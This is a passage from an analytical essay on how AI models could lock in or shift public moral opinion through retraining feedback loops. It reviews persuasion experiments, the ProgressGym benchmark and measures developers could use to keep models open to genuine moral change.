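All of this assumes that what people write doesn't depend on the AI models. In the simple loop model, people do respond to the AI models, and the result changes. Suppose a developer had set the first AI model's position 10 points higher. The difference between the AI models would disappear over the generations, but people would have moved in the meantime and would never move back. They would end up about 1.2 points higher with a at 0.25, and 5 points higher with a at 0.9.

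Whether old values fade depends on whether AI models leave part of people's moral views unchanged. For adults, the evidence suggests that they do, since most changes in survey answers were temporary and most of the effect of AI persuasion faded. But Kiley and Vaisey's results suggest that people settle many of their moral views before adulthood. If children form these views partly in conversation with AI models, the next generation's lasting moral views will already reflect the models' influence. No survey has yet followed people who grew up this way into adulthood.

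### What the models assume

Qiu and colleagues assume a fixed true answer, which suits factual questions better than moral ones. If opinion on a practice changes, people's later observations differ from their early ones because the thing they are observing has changed. In the example where confidence quadrupled on each trip, an observation made ten trips after the start has about a millionth of the weight of one made at the beginning, so the group would keep its old view however many people had privately changed their minds. For moral change, the theorem's most important implication may be that even a group that was right at first could not follow later shifts in opinion.

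They also assume that people don't talk to one another. Adding conversations to their model makes lock-in easier if people also double count their friends' opinions. If everyone trusts five friends at 0.1 each, the left side of the condition has to exceed only 0.5 instead of 1, because conversations between friends make up the difference. But people often know where a friend got an opinion and discount it. Friends can also report their own experiences, which would add to g.

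Economists and engineers usually represent how people influence each other's opinions with the DeGroot model, in which each person's new opinion is a weighted average of their neighbours' opinions, as *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations* (2026) explains. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (2026) adds an AI system that combines people's current beliefs into one published signal, which people then include in their averages. A separate parameter sets how quickly the system updates as beliefs change. The paper compares the consensus people eventually reach with the best estimate they could have made from everything they knew at the start. People receive no outside information after the start, so the model can show whether AI distorts existing knowledge but not whether it blocks a new moral view.

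Trust may not stay constant either. Qiu and colleagues extend their theorem to trust that changes slowly, but only if it remains high enough for the echo to keep growing. People might lose trust as a model's answers become more outdated. In the version of the loop with fixed principles, people stop about 22 points ahead of the principles, and halving b would double that distance. The 2023 survey *Performative Prediction*, which shares its main title with Perdomo and colleagues' paper, describes research in which inaccurate predictions reduce trust and retraining still converges. But people have to notice the problem before they lose trust, and most participants in Jakesch and colleagues' writing experiment did not notice when their assistant was one-sided.

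Finally, most of these models contain a single AI system, but in reality people can choose between several, which could protect variety. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* shows that a mixture of models can be stable even where no single model is, so the loop could settle without one set of values becoming dominant. The survey also describes research in which several developers retrain at the same time and, under suitable conditions, all reach stable models.

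More systems would make lock-in more likely, however, if people treated their agreement as independent confirmation. Someone who gets the same moral answer from three chatbots may count it as three opinions, even though all three learned it from the same people. In Qiu and colleagues' model, three AI systems that each learn from the same 100 people would triple the confidence fed back to those people, and trust of about 0.06 in each direction would be enough for lock-in instead of 0.1.

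## How could developers tell genuine moral change from change their own models caused?

Suppose a developer preparing a new version of a model finds that average support for assisted dying has risen eight points on a 100-point scale since the last version. If people changed their minds for their own reasons, the new version should probably reflect the rise. But if the last version persuaded them, the developer would be training the new version on the old one's opinion. Checking the model against surveys can't distinguish these cases, because a model that helped change public opinion can still match it exactly.

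### What "genuine" could mean

One possible test of whether a moral change is genuine is whether it would have happened without the models. Researchers can apply this test, at least roughly, but it is too strict for deciding which changes a model should follow, because technology and institutions have always influenced morals. *Understanding value change* discusses the birth control pill's alleged effect on sexual morality. If the pill did change people's views about sex, few would say that the new views were not really theirs. Newspapers, churches and schools also shape opinion, often deliberately. AI models differ in that developers may then retrain them on the opinions the models caused.

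A change could also count as genuine if it is for the better, but a survey cannot establish that. *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (2026) cites large-scale lockdowns as a moral reversal that people widely justified as necessary. People still dispute whether that was an improvement, and a developer that followed only the changes it considered improvements would be applying its own moral views.

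Finally, people might endorse a change on reflection, keeping their new view after learning how a model had influenced them and hearing the best arguments on the other side. In a related philosophical method, wide reflective equilibrium, a person adjusts particular judgements, general principles and background beliefs until they fit together. *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (2025) applies this method to AI and lists adapting to shifting social norms among the challenges. Researchers could test endorsement by telling participants about the influence and asking them again, but the result might still be ambiguous. When Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned participants about a biased writing assistant, the participants' attitudes shifted anyway, either because the arguments convinced them or because a warning is not enough to undo the effect.

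### Legitimate value change

Ammann (2023) claims in *1. Premise one* that people's values are malleable, and argues in the next post of the series that some changes of value are legitimate and others are not, depending on how they came about. Judging a change by its result is difficult because a person whose values have changed also judges by a different standard.

The post compares three people who come to love jazz. One finds it boring but suspects he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening carefully. Another joins a cult that uses psychological pressure and drugs to make its members love jazz. The third keeps watching videos that a recommendation system offers and becomes obsessed. The listener's change seems legitimate and the cult member's does not, while the viewer's is unclear. Ammann suggests that legitimacy depends on how far people direct the process themselves and can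 slow, stop or redirect it.

By this standard, someone who asks a model for the case against eating meat and argues with its answers resembles the listener. Most participants in Jakesch and colleagues' experiment did not notice that their writing assistant was one-sided, and people can't stop an influence they haven't noticed. A survey can't show which kind of influence people experienced, but developers have some control over it, because they can decide whether a model argues for a view unasked and whether it mentions the other side.

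Childhood is a problem for the account because people seem to settle many of their moral views then, without having chosen their parents or schools. If self-direction were the only test, few people's moral views would clearly pass. Ammann acknowledges that the account is incomplete and plans to test it on parenting and education.

The account also rules out some changes that people would welcome. Someone might agree to a process they can't stop halfway, such as crossing a hanging bridge where stopping is dangerous, and be glad of it both before and afterwards. The account would even forbid pressing a button that instantly made everyone peaceful. Ammann accepts such losses because dropping the requirement could allow much worse changes.

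Another objection is that people's basic values never change, only their views about what those values imply. Someone who came to support same-sex marriage may always have valued fairness and later realised that it applied to marriage. The important question would then be whether the model had told them the truth.

### Comparing opinion before and after ChatGPT

The simplest test of whether models caused a change uses surveys that began before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Researchers extend the earlier trend and see whether opinion departs from it. A departure shows that the trend changed but doesn't identify the cause. For example, American acceptance of same-sex relationships was flat up to 1990, then rose about 45 points by 2018. Anyone using this test would have credited the whole rise to whatever was new in the early 1990s, such as the World Wide Web.

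Surveys also miss some kinds of change, because repeating an old question mainly shows how far a view has spread. *A Pluralistic Model of Technology-Driven Value Change* (Nickel, 2025) draws on the philosopher Nicholas Rescher's account of how values change. A society can adopt or abandon a value, spread it to more people, rank it differently, apply it to new things, or change the standard for living up to it.

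The best worked example of separating causes is about word use rather than morals. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) analysed 824,634 podcast episodes that a classifier had labelled unscripted. They compared human texts with versions edited by ChatGPT to find the words ChatGPT uses more than people do, and "delve" ranked at or near the top. For each word, they then built a "synthetic control", a weighted mix of other words whose combined use had followed the same path before ChatGPT's release. This mix estimated how often people would have said the word without ChatGPT.

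In science and technology podcasts, the use of "delve" was about 44% above this estimate 13 to 18 months after ChatGPT's release. The words ChatGPT favoured most also rose most, and 28 of the top 36 became more common. There was almost no rise when the analysis was repeated as if ChatGPT had appeared at earlier dates. "Delve" later fell to about 15% below the estimate, as people came to recognise it as a sign of AI writing.

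Researchers could look for a similar pattern in moral opinion. They would record how far a model's default answers differed from public opinion at its release, then check whether opinion moved towards the model most on the questions with the largest gaps. The evidence would be stronger if opinion changed direction when a new version took a different stance. But Yakura and colleagues had monthly data on 3,535 word stems, whereas moral surveys repeat far fewer questions every year or two. Models may also have learned which way society was already moving, in which case opinion would approach their answers even if they had no influence on it.

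Developers could also release a new model in some countries before others and compare the changes in each. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) studied Change.org, which gave full access to its AI writing tool in the United States, Great Britain and Canada eleven weeks before Australia. The effect of access is the change in the early countries minus the change in Australia over the same weeks. However, eleven weeks is probably too short to detect moral change.

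### Comparing people who use AI with people who don't

Suppose 60% of heavy users of AI support some practice, against 45% of light users. Models may have persuaded the heavy users, or people who already supported the practice may be keener on new technology and so use AI more. *Who Bears the Risk When Generative AI Enters Transport?* (2026) acknowledges the same ambiguity in its own comparison of AI use with attitudes to AI, even though it controls for age, education, income and political ideology. Comparing heavy and light users can also understate the models' influence, because light users read AI-written pages and talk to heavy users.

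Panel studies can show whether AI use or the change of opinion came first. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months. On a single question about emotional isolation, more chatbot use predicted more loneliness later. On a broader measure, feeling less connected predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use did not significantly predict feeling less connected. The apparent direction of causation depended on the measure, and the same could happen with moral opinion. A panel study also can't rule out an outside cause, such as starting university, that changes both a person's AI use and their values.

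Existing panel surveys are mostly about AI itself. A series of six surveys of Americans by the Leibniz-Institut für Wissensmedien tracks their use of AI and attitudes to it, and *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) compares acceptance of AI before and after ChatGPT. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 members of its standing panel about AI in February 2026. Adding a few moral questions to an existing panel and repeating them for several years would cost little compared with starting a new one.

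### Changing a model's answers at random

Random assignment avoids the bias that can arise when people choose for themselves whether to use AI. Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, instructed one version of GPT-4o to reason from moral rules, such as a ban on harming people, and another to reason from total wellbeing. In the first study, 124 people judged 20 dilemmas alone, discussed them with one of the two versions a week later, and judged them alone again two weeks after that.

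In half of the dilemmas, harming someone brings a better overall outcome, and in the other half it doesn't. Comparing the shares of harmful actions that a person rejects in each half gives two scores:

```
weight on outcomes =
  share rejected when harm does not pay
  − share rejected when harm pays

weight on rules =
  share rejected when harm pays
  ÷ (1 − weight on outcomes)
```

Someone who rejects 90% of the harmful actions whose benefits don't outweigh the harm and 50% of those whose benefits do would score 0.4 on outcomes and 0.83 on rules.

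Immediately after the discussions, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations on rules and 0.98 on outcomes, with each group leaning toward its model. Two weeks later the differences were 0.53 and 0.73. Participants judged the same dilemmas each time, so some may have remembered their earlier answers, although the researchers think two weeks is long enough to limit this.

The second study involved 274 Americans, including a control group that had no AI. After the dilemmas, participants rated 11 proposed policies that the models had not been told to discuss, including abortion rights, gun restrictions and compulsory military service. The rule-based model made people more attached to rules, which was associated with less willingness to vote for any of the 11 policies. Lyu and colleagues suggest that people who think in rules avoid actions that might be wrong, which favours keeping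 things as they are. The outcome-based model had no consistent effect on votes.

A model might slow moral change on an issue it has never discussed, so a developer who searched conversations about abortion for signs of persuasion would miss this influence. However, the evidence for this comes from a statistical analysis of how the effect passed through people's moral scores. The researchers randomly assigned the models but could not assign those scores, so this evidence is weaker than a direct comparison of the groups' votes.

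In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate the immorality of various acts from 1 to 9. A chatbot then argued for leniency about acts they had rated above 5 and strictness about those below. The lenient conversations lowered the average rating from 7.5 to 7.0, and it was 6.8 two weeks later. Among the 26 people who also had strict conversations and returned two weeks later, the average rating of the acts discussed in them rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then to 4.7.

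The chatbot always argued for ratings closer to the middle of the scale, but extreme ratings tend to drift that way anyway when people answer twice. Acts discussed with a neutral chatbot were initially rated about 5.5 on average, so they would show little of this drift. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this drift as an explanation.

Neither experiment followed people for more than about two weeks, so the effects may have faded later, as those in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments did. Both chatbots also had instructions to favor a particular view. There is less evidence about ordinary answers, but *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026) reports research in which accurate AI summaries of history, written in response to neutral questions, subtly shifted readers' opinions.

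A longer test would assign people to use AI normally for months. *Does AI Use Make People More Conservative or More Progressive?* proposes a six-month trial with 600 to 900 adults, some of whom would use a model instructed to give balanced views. It has no results yet. Developers could run much larger experiments by varying their products' default answers, but doing so secretly would change people's values in a way that is unacceptable on Ammann's account.

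A milder option is to randomise the questions instead of the people. A developer could pick half of a list of disputed moral questions at random, have its model stay neutral on those, and let it answer the rest as usual. If opinion moved more towards the model's usual position on the questions it answered as usual than on the neutral ones, the model would be a likely cause. The list would have to be long, because opinions on different moral questions change at very different speeds for other reasons.

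Experiments can also put an upper bound on how much of an observed change models could have caused. In Hackenburg and colleagues' follow-up, 1.9 points of a conversation's effect lasted. At that rate, if everyone had one conversation about assisted dying and every model argued in favor, the conversations would explain only about a quarter of the eight-point rise in support. Several conversations each could explain all of it if their effects added up. The developer would need to know how often people discuss the issue with models, which it can estimate from its own records. It could then discount the part its models probably caused, but that would also discard any of those changes that people endorse on reflection.

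### Learning from nine centuries of text

Researchers can't observe today's society without AI, but they can study earlier centuries. Qiu and colleagues built ProgressGym, which they describe as the first alignment research framework to include change over time. They collected 38 gigabytes of text from 1221 to 2022, mostly in English, and further trained small and large versions of Meta's Llama 3 on each century's text. The resulting 18 models stand in for people from the 13th to the 21st century.

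The imitation is imperfect because Llama 3 had already learned from modern text. When asked how God and the King are related, the 13th-century model calls God the ultimate ruler, but then describes what happens "in many monarchies", as a modern encyclopaedia would. The researchers also used a language model to clean the old documents and put them into modern English, which may have introduced some modern assumptions. In their tests, the models had limited ability to reflect historical trends in values.

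To compare moral views, the researchers asked each model up to 5,104 questions and summarised its answers as 19 numbers. They then set three tasks that advance one century at a time. An algorithm must follow each century's values, predict the values of later centuries, or co-evolve with people whose values it influences. In the last task, the score depends on how close the simulated people's values stay to those people actually held in later centuries.

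Qiu and colleagues compared ordinary retraining on each century's answers with training on a forecast of preferences. If the 17th-century model rejected an answer (−1) and the 18th-century model preferred it (+1), extending a straight line through those values gives +3 for the 19th century, and the algorithm counts that example three times. A more complex forecast fits a curve and predicts two centuries ahead. The scores below come from direct preference optimisation, with each round starting from the previous round's model.

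| Task | Full marks | Retraining on current answers | Straight-line forecast | Curved forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow | 8 | 7.03 | 6.95 | 6.68 |
| Predict | 45 | 31.7 | 31.3 | 30.1 |
| Co-evolve | 45 | 36.7 | 36.5 | 39.0 |

Ordinary retraining came closest to both current and future values. Forecasting helped only in the co-evolution task, where ordinary retraining with a reward model still scored 38.6, almost as high as the best forecast. The researchers call the results exploratory. The scores are also hard to interpret because some basic moral values barely differed between the century models, and the main results leave out a model that is never updated, which might also have scored well.

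The co-evolution task is the closest to a developer's problem, but it may simulate only half of the feedback loop. In the published pseudocode, the AI model influences the simulated people, but in each century it learns from the original historical model instead of from those people. If the software works the same way, the AI model never relearns its own opinions from the people it influenced. The task also requires knowing what happened without AI, which a developer in 2026 does not know about the 2020s.

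Forecasting is meant to prevent lock-in by training a model on the values people would have reached without its influence. This works only if the forecast is based on observations free of AI influence. Forecasts that use observations from after 2022 would increasingly extend changes that models had helped to cause.

*AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026) places ProgressGym among several attempts to make alignment respond to gradual changes in norms. Another method judges how well a system satisfies different groups over a sequence of decisions instead of in a single answer. That method also dates from 2024, so it developed alongside ProgressGym rather than building on it. Qiu's 2025 study of lock-in more clearly continues ProgressGym's work, although it used real conversations and simulated opinions instead of historical text.

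### Keeping retraining open to change

A developer can keep a model open to new views without knowing exactly what caused those views. Each of the main measures addresses a different way that old values return.

| Measure | Route it addresses | Main cost | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dated text that people verifiably wrote | AI-written text in the corpus | Less text, and checks that discard some human writing | People may write down views they got from a model |
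| New ratings from a representative sample | Old ratings and verdicts in post-training | Recruiting and paying raters for each version | Raters may already share the model's views |
| Scheduled public revision of principles | Principles that stay fixed while opinion moves | Staff time and pressure from organised groups | The company still decides |
| Several models with different values | One model's influence on everyone | Separate post-training and testing for each | People may choose the model that agrees with them |

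New ratings look like the best value. If 1,000 people each compared 200 pairs of answers at a minute per pair, the work would take about 3,300 hours and cost about £20,000 at the £6 an hour that Lyu and colleagues paid. Good recruitment would add to that, but the total would still be far less than the cost of training a large model. Bhatia and colleagues' experiments suggest that the pairs would also have to express different moral positions.

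The size of the sample limits how quickly a developer can detect moral change. With 1,000 raters in each round and opinion near 50%, the difference between two rounds has a margin of error of about 4.4 points. Opinion on same-sex relationships has recently changed by about 1.8 points a year, and a shift at that speed would take two to three years to exceed the margin. A shift of four points a decade would take about 11 years. With 10,000 raters the margin falls to 1.4 points, and the same shifts would take under a year and about three and a half years. Retraining every few months therefore doesn't help a model follow most moral changes any sooner, unless the samples are very large.

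Developers also need to change the questions they ask raters. Ammann's series warns that explicit measures narrow people's attention, as when a student who cares about grades neglects curiosity. A developer who always asked the same questions would track the answers closely but miss new moral concerns. Developers could keep some questions for comparison over time and let raters propose others.

A published schedule for revising principles would help because the company would regularly have to say what it had changed or decided to keep. Without a schedule, principles can stay fixed because nobody raises the matter, which in the loop model can stop change altogether. Open comment periods favour people with time and strong opinions. Qiu and colleagues also mention drawing principles from demographically representative samples, but note that such data is limited in volume and in how much it can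 express.

Of these measures, only offering several models directly reduces how much everyone hears the same view. The models could share a pretrained base, which would save most of the training cost, and differ only in post-training. Researchers could also test whether the models influence users' views by checking whether each model's users moved towards its position.

### When opinion gets worse

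A model that follows opinion closely also follows it when it worsens. Before 1991, a model trained each year on ratings from the same group of American adults would have grown less accepting of same-sex relationships, as existing cohorts did, and might then have encouraged the decline in acceptance. Forecasting with Qiu and colleagues' method would have extended the decline rather than prevented it, because the method makes no assumption about which direction is progress.

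Following opinion more slowly gives some protection. Suppose support for torture rises by 15 points for two years after a terrorist attack, then returns to normal. A model that reflected the average of the last five annual surveys would move by six points at most. But it would take five years to fully reflect a lasting 15-point change in favour of a persecuted minority.

A developer could instead keep a few principles fixed regardless of public opinion, much as Anthropic keeps some absolute prohibitions. That would stop a model from following its users into cruelty if the developer chose the right principles. In the earlier example of a slave-trading port in 1700, the developer might well have protected the right to own slaves. Publishing the principles, with reasons, would at least let people challenge such a mistake.
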